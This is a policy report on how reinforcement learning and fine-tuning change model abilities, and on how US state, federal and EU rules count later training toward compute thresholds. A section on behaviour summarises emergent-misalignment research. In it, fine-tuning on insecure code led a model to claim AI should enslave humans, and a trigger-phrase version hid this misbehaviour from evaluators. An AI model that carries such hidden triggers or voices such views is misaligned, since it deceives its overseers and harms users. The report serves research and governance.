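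Cursor, a company that makes programming software, reports in *Introducing Composer 1.5* that post-training its coding model took more compute than pre-training the base model. Cursor scaled up reinforcement learning 20-fold on the same base model as the previous version, and scores on its internal coding benchmark kept rising. It published neither compute total, so we can't tell whether the post-training was large in absolute terms or the base model was small. Still, the proportion is far above the 1% that Heim and Koessler described in 2024 as usual for fine-tuning.

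The same amount of compute also improves a model more at some stages of training than at others. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI would have gained almost nothing by using o1's extra compute for more pre-training. The scaling law that Kaplan and colleagues found supports this. Its exponent is 0.05, so 10% more compute lowers the loss by only about 0.5%.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* seems to suggest the opposite. In pre-training, a model gets feedback on every token, but in reinforcement learning on a long task, it may write a million tokens and then learn only whether it succeeded, which is at most one bit of information. By the paper's estimate, reinforcement learning on the longest tasks yields roughly a millionth as much information per FLOP as pre-training.

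Both can be true. A model that already knows the mathematics may learn a lot from one bit of information about which approach succeeded, and the problems used to train o1's generation of models were probably much shorter than a million tokens. But the Oxford argument is a good reason not to extrapolate from o1. The tenfold gain for a tenth more compute came from the first round of a new technique, when gains required the least compute, and the next gain may require far more.

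### Faster progress since 2024

Epoch AI's capabilities index combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale. The best score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024, and by about 15 points a year from then until December 2025, when the data end. The speedup roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, but the timing alone does not show that they caused it.

However, the dates don't fit very well. The 90% confidence interval for the turning point runs from March 2023 to August 2024, so it ends before OpenAI released the o1 preview. The estimate also rests on only 17 record-setting scores. Two straight lines fit those scores better than one, but Epoch AI did not test a curve that steepens gradually, which would have no turning point. Even a perfect match in timing would not show that reasoning training caused the faster progress, because developers were also improving their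 data and pre-training methods and spending more on both.

Scores for the same model before and after training are better evidence. On this index, o1 scores about 142 and the November 2024 version of GPT-4o scores about 130. If o1 did start from GPT-4o, reasoning training and longer thinking together added as much as about ten months of progress at the faster rate. This makes it likely that reasoning training contributed to the acceleration, but not that it started the acceleration.

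### New abilities or existing ones?

After reinforcement learning, a model may score higher because it solves problems it could never solve before, or because it solves the same problems more often. Researchers have argued since 2025 about which explanation is right, and this is the most important question about reinforcement learning for a regulator deciding when to test a model.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to separate the two with a measure called pass@k. The model gets k attempts at each problem, and a problem counts as solved if at least one attempt is correct. If the chance of success in a single attempt is p, then

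pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model has a 10% chance of solving each of two problems. Reinforcement learning raises its chance on the first to 90% and lowers its chance on the second to zero. With one attempt per problem, the average score rises from 10% to 45%, which looks like a large gain in ability. With 100 attempts per problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only one.

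Yue and colleagues found this pattern when they compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by reinforcement learning, on mathematics, coding and questions about images. The trained versions did better when each model had one attempt, but the base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of maths and science questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems at 128 attempts. In a separate training run, accuracy on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

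With enough attempts, a model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning, so the team read the solutions to the hardest problems. The base model had solved 25 such problems in a set of school maths questions, and for 24 of them at least one solution was sound. The team also found that the base models assigned high probability to the solutions that the trained models wrote. They concluded that reinforcement learning, as developers then practised it, made a model better at finding solutions it could already produce but did not enable it to produce new kinds. Distillation did, because the model could learn new methods from its teacher model.

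#### Evidence of real expansion

Yue and colleagues suggested that longer training, or training in which a model interacts with an environment, might give a different result. Others have tried both. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theoretical work on language models, describes an experiment in which long training with periodic resets led models to strategies absent from the base model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports higher pass@256 for models from three families. Its method finds problems at the edge of the model's ability, supplies guidance from a teacher, and then applies reinforcement learning. Some of the new ability may therefore have come from the teacher, as it does in distillation.

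Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested a 7-billion-parameter model that could search a set of documents. On 100 questions that required two searches, the second depending on the result of the first, the original model solved 77 within 64 attempts and the version trained by reinforcement learning solved 81. The trained version solved five questions that the original did not, and failed one that the original solved. If the training had no effect, a split at least that uneven would still occur about one time in five, so this is weak evidence that the training helped.

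Their other comparison is stronger. The team fine-tuned a second copy of the model on expert solutions to the same 200 training problems, and this copy solved only 73 problems. The reinforcement-learning version solved nine that the copy could not and failed on only one that it could, so the two methods evidently changed the model differently. Mathematics was not part of the training, and the number of mathematics problems the model could solve stayed at 84 after reinforcement learning.

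Chess experiments by Shen and colleagues gave mixed evidence on whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities. On easy puzzles, it made moves that the fine-tuned model already preferred more likely. On hard puzzles, it sometimes did the same for correct moves that had been nearly absent, but it also made wrong moves more likely. For the larger models, the share of puzzles solved at least once in 16 attempts hardly changed.

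Much of the disagreement is over what counts as "nearly absent." No experiment can distinguish a success rate of zero from one in a million, and Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random typing would eventually produce a correct proof. Whether an ability counts as new therefore depends on how many attempts a researcher gives the base model.

#### The latest experiments

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school maths problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. With random sampling, the original model was already correct in 23.5% of single attempts, and it solved all 29 problems within 64 attempts. The paper nonetheless concludes that sustained training can modestly improve reasoning.

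Zhang and colleagues had a 4-billion-parameter base model solve 120 AIME problems, but used the reinforcement-learning version's token wherever the two models' top-ranked tokens differed, which was at about 4% of positions. The base model alone scored 10.0%, the trained model 19.3%, and the mixture 18.4%, so the substitutions recovered about 90% of the gain from training. Making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model always did, was enough to recover 35% of the gain.

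The base model wrote 96% of the text, which supports the view that it already had most of the necessary skill. But the other 4% mattered. When Zhang and colleagues used the base model's top choice at those positions, after the same opening word, the score reached only 14.7%. The trained model had learned when to choose differently from the base model.

*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) is the broadest comparison so far. Yang tested 20 publicly released models, of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, against the original models they were trained from, and split each gain into three parts. Finishing is the gain from reaching an answer before hitting the length limit. Reliability is the gain from being right more often among finished answers. Reach is the gain on problems that the original model got wrong in all eight attempts, minus the loss on problems that the newly trained model got wrong in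 all eight.

Reach never added more than 2.1 percentage points on any of the four sets of physics and maths problems. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved, and only 3.5% of these successes held up on further sampling or a reading of the solution. When the length limit was tight, most of the change came from finishing answers within it. On one group of problems, the trained models scored 68% under a tight limit. The original models' score on the same problems rose from 44% to 80% once they could write up to 64,000 tokens.

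All 20 comparisons started from models that could already reason at length, many of them through distillation from a stronger model. Yang's results therefore show that a further round of reinforcement learning rarely extends what such models can do, but they don't cover the step from a raw base model to its first reasoning version.

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey that covers both sides, suggests that what training adds depends on how close a task is to the limit of the base model's ability. Training makes success more frequent on tasks the model can already do, and it may produce new abilities near the limit. This fits the way GRPO works, since a problem with no successful attempts provides nothing to reinforce. It also fits Cursor's experience with its next coding model. The company continued pre-training an open-weight base, mainly on code,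 before reinforcement learning. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush describes better results from reinforcement learning when the continued pre-training had reduced the loss further.

On balance, the published experiments support Yue and colleagues' conclusion for single-answer problems in maths and science, but show small expansions of ability in tool use and at the edge of a model's competence. However, the experiments used small models, with up to 32 billion parameters in the work of Yue and colleagues and of Yang, and fewer than 10 billion in several others. Commercial developers now train much larger models on longer and more varied tasks, where expansion seems most likely.

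### Would one test after pre-training be enough?

If the base model sets the limit on a model's abilities, a regulator could in theory learn what it needs from one well-conducted test after pre-training, because later reinforcement learning would bring the model closer to a limit that evaluators had already measured. If reinforcement learning can raise that limit, the first test goes out of date and the developer has to report again.

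The experiments suggest that a "well-conducted" evaluation would need to give the model dozens or hundreds of attempts at each task, let it write at length, and include a reliable way to identify the successes. Identifying successes is feasible for a maths problem or an attempt to break into a test computer, because a program can confirm the result. It is much harder for advice on growing a dangerous pathogen, because an expert would have to judge each of several hundred answers, and some would need to be checked in a laboratory.

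Even a perfect measurement of the ceiling would leave out reliability, which matters in long tasks. Suppose a task has ten steps and the model must get every one right. A model that succeeds at each step half the time completes the task about once in a thousand attempts. A model that succeeds at each step 95% of the time completes it in about 60% of attempts. By the pass@k standard, with k large enough, the two models have the same ability. But the second would be far more useful to someone who wants to misuse a model and can't tell a good answer from a bad one.

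The dispute over new abilities therefore matters less to the design of a reporting rule than it first appears. An early test is useful as a warning, and Davidson and colleagues suggest leaving a "safety buffer" for future improvements by applying protective measures at a lower level of ability than the one considered dangerous. But choosing the size of that buffer requires forecasting how much post-training will add, and the estimates above range from nothing to a factor of several thousand, depending on the technique and the test.

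Soon after the first reasoning models appeared, Caputo (2025) argued in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that if progress shifts away from ever larger pre-training runs, rules built around those runs will no longer fit the technology, and regulators will have to watch more companies developing AI in more varied ways. A second report need not require a new programme of tests. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until a model meets their specifications, so they already have later results that a law could require them to share.

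### Changes in behaviour

A regulator might want to know about a model's behavior as well as its abilities. Post-training determines how a model behaves, and it can make a model dangerous without teaching it to do anything new.

The best-known demonstration is *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Betley, Tan and colleagues. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant responding to coding requests with insecure code, without mentioning the security flaws. They then asked the model about subjects other than programming. On a selection of open-ended questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as asserting that AI should enslave humans or offering harmful advice. The original GPT-4o never did so on these questions.

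A model fine-tuned on secure code behaved normally, and so did one fine-tuned on the same insecure code with user requests explaining that it was for a computer security class. The flawed code alone evidently didn't cause the misalignment, and the misaligned model seems to have generalised from the apparent intention to deceive the user. In another version, the team trained the model to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a particular phrase. The model then gave misaligned answers only when that phrase was present, so an evaluator who didn't know it would have found nothing wrong.

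Other researchers have since produced the effect with different data. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo et al., 2025) used bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement to take up dangerous sports. Up to 40% of the resulting answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared in models with as few as 500 million parameters. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that further fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples could restore normal behaviour, so the problem takes little training to fix once someone notices it.

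Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards, even when the person doing it has no such aim.

Changes like these take almost no compute. Betley and colleagues also observed the effect, in a weaker form, in an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters. Even if each of the 6,000 examples was 1,000 tokens long, fine-tuning that model would take about 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP by the 6ND formula, less than one eight-millionth of the EU's threshold. Lowering the threshold would not solve the problem, because fine-tuning on secure code took about as much compute as fine-tuning on insecure code, but only the insecure code changed how the model treated people.

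## How do US laws treat a model that has been modified?

The first US reporting rule set a compute threshold without specifying whether fine-tuning counted towards it. Most rules drafted since then count it, usually by adding its compute to that of the original run. Even so, a modified model can be well above the threshold without anyone having to report it, because the laws also define who must report and when, and those definitions don't always match.

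### Executive Order 14110

Section 4.2(a) of Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) required the Secretary of Commerce to collect information from companies developing, or intending to develop, powerful general-purpose models. The companies had to describe their training plans, how they protected the model weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw out harmful behaviour.

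Section 4.2(b) applied these duties to any model "trained using a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26" operations. This threshold and the lower one for biological models were provisional, and the Secretary could replace them.

The order did not define "trained". Fine-tuning is a kind of training, so a developer could reasonably have included it in the total. But the order gave no instruction to add the stages together, and it did not specify whether a company that modified someone else's model should include the original run. Companies had to provide information "on an ongoing basis" rather than after a particular event, so the requirement could have covered later changes to a model already above the threshold.

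The order did allow for modification in its definition of a dual-use foundation model, its term for the models it covered. A model could qualify if it "could be easily modified to exhibit" a high level of performance at dangerous tasks, even if the developer had added safeguards before giving people access. A company therefore couldn't take its model out of scope by training it to refuse harmful requests. But this condition applied in addition to the compute threshold, so it didn't extend the order to models below that threshold.

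### The Commerce Department's proposal

In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a regulation to put the order into practice. Under the proposal (Federal Register, 2024), a company would notify the bureau every quarter if it had carried out, or planned to carry out within six months, "any AI model training run using more than 10^26" operations. The bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them. The bureau left biological models for a separate survey.

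Unlike the order, the proposal defined training. The definition was "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power", with RLHF given as an example. Fine-tuning was therefore a training run, but the proposal didn't specify whether companies should add runs together. Suppose a company used 8 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. If each process is a separate run, neither reaches the threshold and the company doesn't have to report. If "training run" means everything that went into the model, the total is 1.2 × 10^26 and the company has to report. The phrase "any AI model training run" fits the separate count better.

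The proposal was also inconsistent about what a company had to disclose after its first report. The company would have had to keep filing until seven quarters had passed with nothing new. In the bureau's introduction, this meant no "additions, updates, or changes" to the information already given, so a substantially retrained model would probably have counted as new. Under the regulation itself, the company only had to confirm that it had no new training runs or computing clusters above the thresholds. It could therefore have changed its model as often as it liked with small amounts of training and still confirmed that it had nothing to report.

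The bureau expected the rule to affect at most 15 companies, which would spend about 5,000 hours a year in total complying. Writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Omaar (2024) criticised the rule's use of compute thresholds in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*. The bureau never finished the rule. AGORA, a database of AI laws, still listed it as a proposal in November 2024 in its entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), and Trump revoked the order behind it in January 2025.

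### SB 1047 and its separate line for fine-tuning

In 2024, California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that dealt with modified models in more detail than any American law has since. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) analyses the June version of the bill, which defined a "covered model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. The rules for a modified covered model depended on how much compute the modification used.

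- With at least 3 × 10^25 operations of fine-tuning, they created a new covered model and became its developer, with all of a developer's duties.
- With less fine-tuning than that, they created a "covered model derivative", for which the original developer kept some responsibility.
- An unmodified copy was also a derivative, and so was a copy that someone had changed without fine-tuning, for instance by connecting it to tools or removing its safeguards.

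The version the legislature passed in August added a cost test, so fine-tuning created a new covered model only if it also cost more than $10 million.

The second line divided responsibility between the company that trained a model and the people who changed it. Without one, the drafters would have had to either hold the original developer responsible for every later version, even if another company had spent tens of millions of dollars modifying it, or treat every customer who fine-tuned a model as a developer, with a duty to write a safety protocol and certify compliance every year.

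The threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations was 30% of the compute that made a model covered, a larger share than later training added to o1 or DeepSeek-R1. Similar modifications to a model trained with 10^26 operations would therefore have produced derivatives. Because the threshold was fixed, it would have been only 3% of the original compute for a base model trained with 10^27 operations. The cost test would have made little difference at first, because 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $21 million at the 2024 prices that Heim and Koessler used.

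Fine-tuning on insecure code, the smallest modification described above, would have fallen short of the threshold by a factor of about 25 million. The bill would still have classed the result as a derivative if the base model was covered. Before releasing a covered model, the original developer would have had to take reasonable measures to stop the model and its derivatives from causing mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

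Developers of open-weight models had reason to object to that duty, since they can't see or control what strangers do with the weights. But the bill's opponents, who included the California Chamber of Commerce and the technology trade associations TechNet and the Chamber of Progress, concentrated on another provision, which required developers to be able to shut their models down. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, they called this technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development. The committee replied that developers would need to shut down only the models they controlled. That was a fair answer about shutdown, but the duty to take reasonable measures applied to derivatives whether or not the developer controlled them.

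Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public false confidence, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also asked for rules based more firmly on evidence, and appointed the working group that later wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*.

### SB 53 adds the stages together

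Newsom signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the statute, which defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total must include the original run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". The law has no category for derivatives and no separate threshold for fine-tuning.

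This settles the example that the Commerce proposal left open. A model with 8 × 10^25 operations of pre-training and 4 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning is a frontier model in California, although neither stage alone would make it one. The developer can't avoid the law by splitting one long training process into several runs.

Cumulative counting doesn't extend to distillation. If a developer trains a small model from scratch on a frontier model's outputs, nothing in the definition adds the frontier model's compute to the small model's total. Highly specialised models might also fall outside the law. A foundation model must be trained on broad data, "designed for generality of output" and adaptable to many tasks, so a company that turned a general model into a narrow biology tool could argue that the model no longer meets the definition. SB 53 has no lower threshold for biological models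 that would cover such a tool.

The law's duties depend on revenue as well as compute. A "large frontier developer" is one whose group of companies had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Only these developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their risk assessments. Smaller frontier developers must still report serious incidents and publish basic facts about their models. The report containing these facts is due when a developer releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The statute leaves large developers to define "substantially" in their own frameworks.

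By January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change these definitions, though only the legislature can change them. The department must consider how easily developers can tell in advance whether the law applies to them, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

### Does light fine-tuning make a company a frontier developer?

Suppose a company downloads an open-weight model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, fine-tunes it with another 10^20, and sells the result in California. The new version is almost certainly a frontier model, because its training total includes the original run, but it is less clear whether the company is a frontier developer.

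The statute defines a frontier developer as a person "who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model" and who, for that model, "has used, or intends to use" at least enough computing power to meet "the technical specifications found in subdivision (i)". The company itself has used a millionth of the required amount, so it isn't a frontier developer if only its own compute counts.

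The opposing argument is that subdivision (i) also contains the requirement to count the original training run. If that requirement applies to the person's compute as well as the model's, all 2 × 10^26 operations count toward the company's total, and it becomes a frontier developer after very little work.

The interpretation that counts only the company's own compute is more convincing. If the original run counted for everybody, anyone who trained a frontier model would automatically meet the compute condition, and the legislature would have had no reason to write it. The bill's findings support this interpretation by describing a wish to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", and the instructions for the yearly review describe frontier developers as ones "who are themselves at the frontier" of AI development.

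That interpretation spares thousands of small companies, but it also means nobody has to report the fine-tuned model. The company that fine-tuned it isn't covered, and the original developer didn't make or release the new version. The same is true of much larger modifications. A company that used 5 × 10^25 operations to retrain somebody else's model would have been a developer under SB 1047, but SB 53 doesn't cover it until its own training exceeds 10^26 operations.

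Two companies could make a frontier model together without either being a frontier developer. One might pre-train an open-weight base with 6 × 10^25 operations, and the other might add 7 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning. This division of work is plausible because post-training Cursor's coding model took more compute than pre-training its base.

A company that has already trained its own frontier model is a frontier developer and must publish a report whenever it releases "a new frontier model", with no exception for one built on another company's weights. The same light fine-tuning could therefore require a report from OpenAI but not from a start-up that has never trained a frontier model.

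### New York and distillation

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley.

The original act set the main threshold at 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute costs. It also covered models made by distillation if the distillation used more than $5 million of compute, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. At Heim and Koessler's prices, $5 million buys about 7 × 10^24 operations, or 7% of the main threshold, so the clause would have covered models that cumulative counting misses.

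In practice, the clause would have covered fewer models than this suggests, because the act applied only to "large developers", which had trained at least one frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on compute for frontier models. The clause would have covered a small model that a leading company distilled from its own large one, but not a start-up that spent $6 million copying the abilities of a competitor's model. It would also have missed most cheap distillation. The researchers who fine-tuned a capable model on 1,000 examples from a leading one needed far less than $5 million of compute.

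The amendments brought New York's law closer to California's. They included the same $500 million revenue test, according to the National Law Review. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) compares a federal proposal with the laws of California, New York and Illinois. It treats the three states' definitions of a frontier model as essentially the same and doesn't list a distillation clause among the notable differences. This suggests that New York has dropped the clause and now counts later training as California does, but the comparison is too general to confirm either point.

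### Illinois

Illinois enacted SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives its starting date as 1 January 2027, the same as New York's. The act copies California's rule for counting compute almost word for word, so fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the 10^26 total. It has no distillation clause. As in California, developers must report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model.

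Illinois defines a frontier developer slightly differently from California, which affects the company in the fine-tuning example. The Illinois definition covers a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications" for such a model, and it omits California's phrase about what the person "has used, or intends to use". A company that fine-tuned with 10^20 operations could still argue that this was all the computing power it trained with, but the argument would be harder to win because the specifications expressly include the original training run.

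Illinois also imposes some duties that don't depend on a release. From 2027, a large frontier developer can't develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. It must renew the statement every year, and whenever the information in it changes materially or the model gets a new owner. From 2028, the developer must also hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the law, including its duty to publish reports on substantially modified models. An auditor could therefore object if the developer decided that a major change wasn't substantial.

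These state laws apply to any developer whose frontier models are accessible to users in the state, wherever the developer is based, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The firm adds that only a handful of models today were trained with more than 10^26 operations, but analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

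### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft of a federal law called the Great American AI Act. They said they wanted comments before introducing a bill (Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Days earlier, Trump had signed an executive order on voluntary testing that set no compute threshold.

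The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* keeps the 10^26 threshold and counts later training, including fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification that "the developer of such model applies to such model". California's wording differs slightly. It refers to changes to "a preceding foundation model", which clearly allows for a new model built on an old one. The federal wording fits a company that keeps training its own model. If another company makes a derivative, it could argue that the derivative is a different model whose "original training run" was the fine-tuning, so the earlier compute would not count.

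If the original run does count, the federal draft would cover more modifiers than California does. It defines a frontier developer as an entity that has trained a frontier model and had over $50 million in revenue the year before, regardless of how much compute the entity itself used. The revenue test would exempt a small start-up that fine-tuned a very large open-weight model, but not an established software company that did the same.

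The draft also defines "substantial modification", which California and Illinois leave to developers. It means "a significant change in how such model is deployed" that makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. The examples are releasing the weights, adding a feature and letting customers fine-tune the model, none of which requires any training. But a developer could change the weights with months of reinforcement learning and then offer the model through the same website with the same features. Read literally, the definition wouldn't cover that update, and the developer would have to report it only if it counted as a new model. The Secretary of Commerce could address this in regulations, since the draft lets the department set criteria for which modifications are substantial.

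#### Would it replace the state laws?

The draft would bar states for three years from making or enforcing any law that specifically regulates the development of an AI model. The Future of Privacy Forum expects this to have the greatest effect on the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, and DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concludes that it could displace all three. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that Trahan had already faced considerable opposition over the idea.

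The draft leaves states free to regulate what happens after a model is deployed, including its distribution and use. California requires developers to report when they release a model, and a state could argue that a rule like this regulates distribution. But its law would still use training compute to decide which models to cover, and the reports describe risk assessments that developers carry out before release. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that many state laws don't neatly separate development from deployment, and fine-tuning a model that is already on sale involves both.

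Obernolte and Trahan introduced the draft's provisions on frontier models as a bill in July 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), returns to California's phrase "a preceding foundation model" but keeps the draft's deployment-based definition of substantial modification. It would require the Commerce Department to issue criteria within 180 days.

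The bill would let the department raise the compute threshold by regulation but not lower it. That makes sense if the main concern is that cheaper computing will bring harmless models into scope. If post-training makes models below the threshold more dangerous, the department would have to ask Congress for a new law.

The bill would override state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting, and its sponsor's summary lists the three state laws among those the bill would displace. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, warns that the bill does not make this override depend on the new federal duties staying in force. If a court struck down the federal reporting rules, the states would still be unable to enforce their own.

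Neither proposal is law. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reported in December that the full draft had not been formally introduced. The July bill will lapse in January 2027 unless the current Congress passes it.

| Instrument | Status | Compute line | Later training | What makes a report due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Revoked January 2025 | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological data | Not specified | Developing a model or intending to, then ongoing |
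| Commerce proposal | Never finalised | 10^26 in a training run | Fine-tuning is a training run, but no instruction to add runs | A run completed or planned within six months, reported quarterly |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed September 2024 | 10^26 and $100 million | Separate line of 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuning, later also $10 million | Safety protocol before training, then yearly certification |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 10^26 | Added to the original run | Release of a new or substantially modified model |
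| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Takes effect January 2027 | 10^26 | Probably as in California | Probably as in California |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect January 2027 | 10^26 | Added to the original run | As in California, plus a yearly disclosure statement |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | 10^26 | Added if the model's own developer does it | Release of a new model, or a significant change in deployment |
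| FRONTIER Act | Introduced July 2026 | 10^26 | Added to the original run | Release of a new model, or a significant change in deployment |

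## How does the EU treat a model that has been modified?

The EU's AI Act, like the American state laws, counts later training towards its compute threshold. But Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's guide for businesses, points out that the Act doesn't specify who has to comply when one company modifies another's model. The European Commission, which enforces the Act's rules on these models through its AI Office, addressed this gap in guidelines issued in July 2025. They treat later training by the original developer as part of the same model, and apply a compute test to modifications by anyone else. They aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines.

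### Article 51 and systemic risk

In the EU, the provider of a general-purpose AI model must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The provider is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) generally treat a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

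Article 51 creates a stricter category for general-purpose models with systemic risk. Providers of these models must also evaluate them, reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. A model belongs in the category if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* concludes that fine-tuning probably counts towards this total, because an explanatory passage in the Act lists it among the activities to include.

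*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) relies on a passage that covers work meant to improve a model "prior to deployment", so it is less clear whether the passage also covers training after release.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model's total training compute passing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. The Commission expects providers to estimate this total before pre-training begins. If the estimate is below the threshold, they should keep monitoring the total throughout the model's life. A model that starts below the threshold could therefore become notifiable during a later round of reinforcement learning.

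The provider can argue that its model is an exception, for instance because it lacks high-impact capabilities. The Commission won't accept safeguards as a reason, since the underlying risk remains. If the Commission accepts the provider's arguments, the provider must notify it again when the facts behind that decision change substantially. Post-training could easily change those facts that much, because it can raise benchmark scores a great deal while adding little to total compute.

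The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as having systemic risk if it judges that the model matches the most advanced ones in ability or impact. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. This power matters most for models that owe much of their ability to post-training. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP in total, so its provider would not have had to notify the Commission under the compute threshold, however capable the model was. According to a footnote in the guidelines, a provider currently has to notify only if its model crosses 10^25 FLOP or if it makes a large enough modification to a model already in the systemic-risk category. A model could therefore meet the legal definition of systemic risk without anyone having to tell the Commission.

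### Later training by the original provider

For the original provider, a model's life cycle begins with the large pre-training run. Anything the provider later develops from that run, before or after release, counts as the same model. The European Commission chose this broad definition because techniques such as distillation and merging weights make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins.

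If SemiAnalysis is right that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the GPT-4o base, the guidelines would treat all of them as one model. Yet in METR's tests, GPT-5 could complete software tasks fifteen times as long as those GPT-4o could complete.

An April draft of the guidelines, the AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission Guidelines* (2025), would have treated some of a provider's own modifications as distinct models, each needing a separate risk assessment. For systemic risk, the threshold for a modification was about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the amount that puts a model in the systemic-risk category. According to Orrick's comparison of the two texts, *EU Commission* (2025), the final guidelines apply the compute test only when another company modifies the model.

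In exchange, the final guidelines require the provider of a model with systemic risk to keep assessing that risk throughout the model's life, with more thorough assessments at regular intervals and before key decisions. This avoids arguments about whether an update is large enough to create a new model. It also means that a provider that has already notified the Commission doesn't have to do so again when it retrains the model into something much stronger.

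Oddly, the broad definition may give new versions of older models more time to comply. The duties began on 2 August 2025, but providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. The guidelines extend this to such models "throughout their entire lifecycle". On a literal reading, a version that a company releases in 2026 gets the later deadline if its base model came onto the market in 2024.

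### What the Code of Practice requires after a change

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, contains more specific triggers. Signing it is voluntary. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral among the companies that have committed to it.

Under the Code's safety and security chapter, a company gives the AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk, explaining why it considers the risks acceptable. The company must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this justification. One example is a material change in what the model can do or tends to do, whether from further post-training, new tools or more inference compute. Serious incidents can also require an update.

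If the company changed the model deliberately, it must complete a full risk assessment and update the report before putting the changed version on the market. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions, such as when a model hasn't changed. Between full assessments, it runs lighter tests at points it chooses in advance, which it can define by training compute, stage of development or time.

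These triggers work much better for post-training than a compute threshold does. Training on a few thousand examples could require a new assessment, and so could adding a tool without any further training. The weakness is that the company judges whether a change is material, much as large developers in California define "substantially modified" for themselves.

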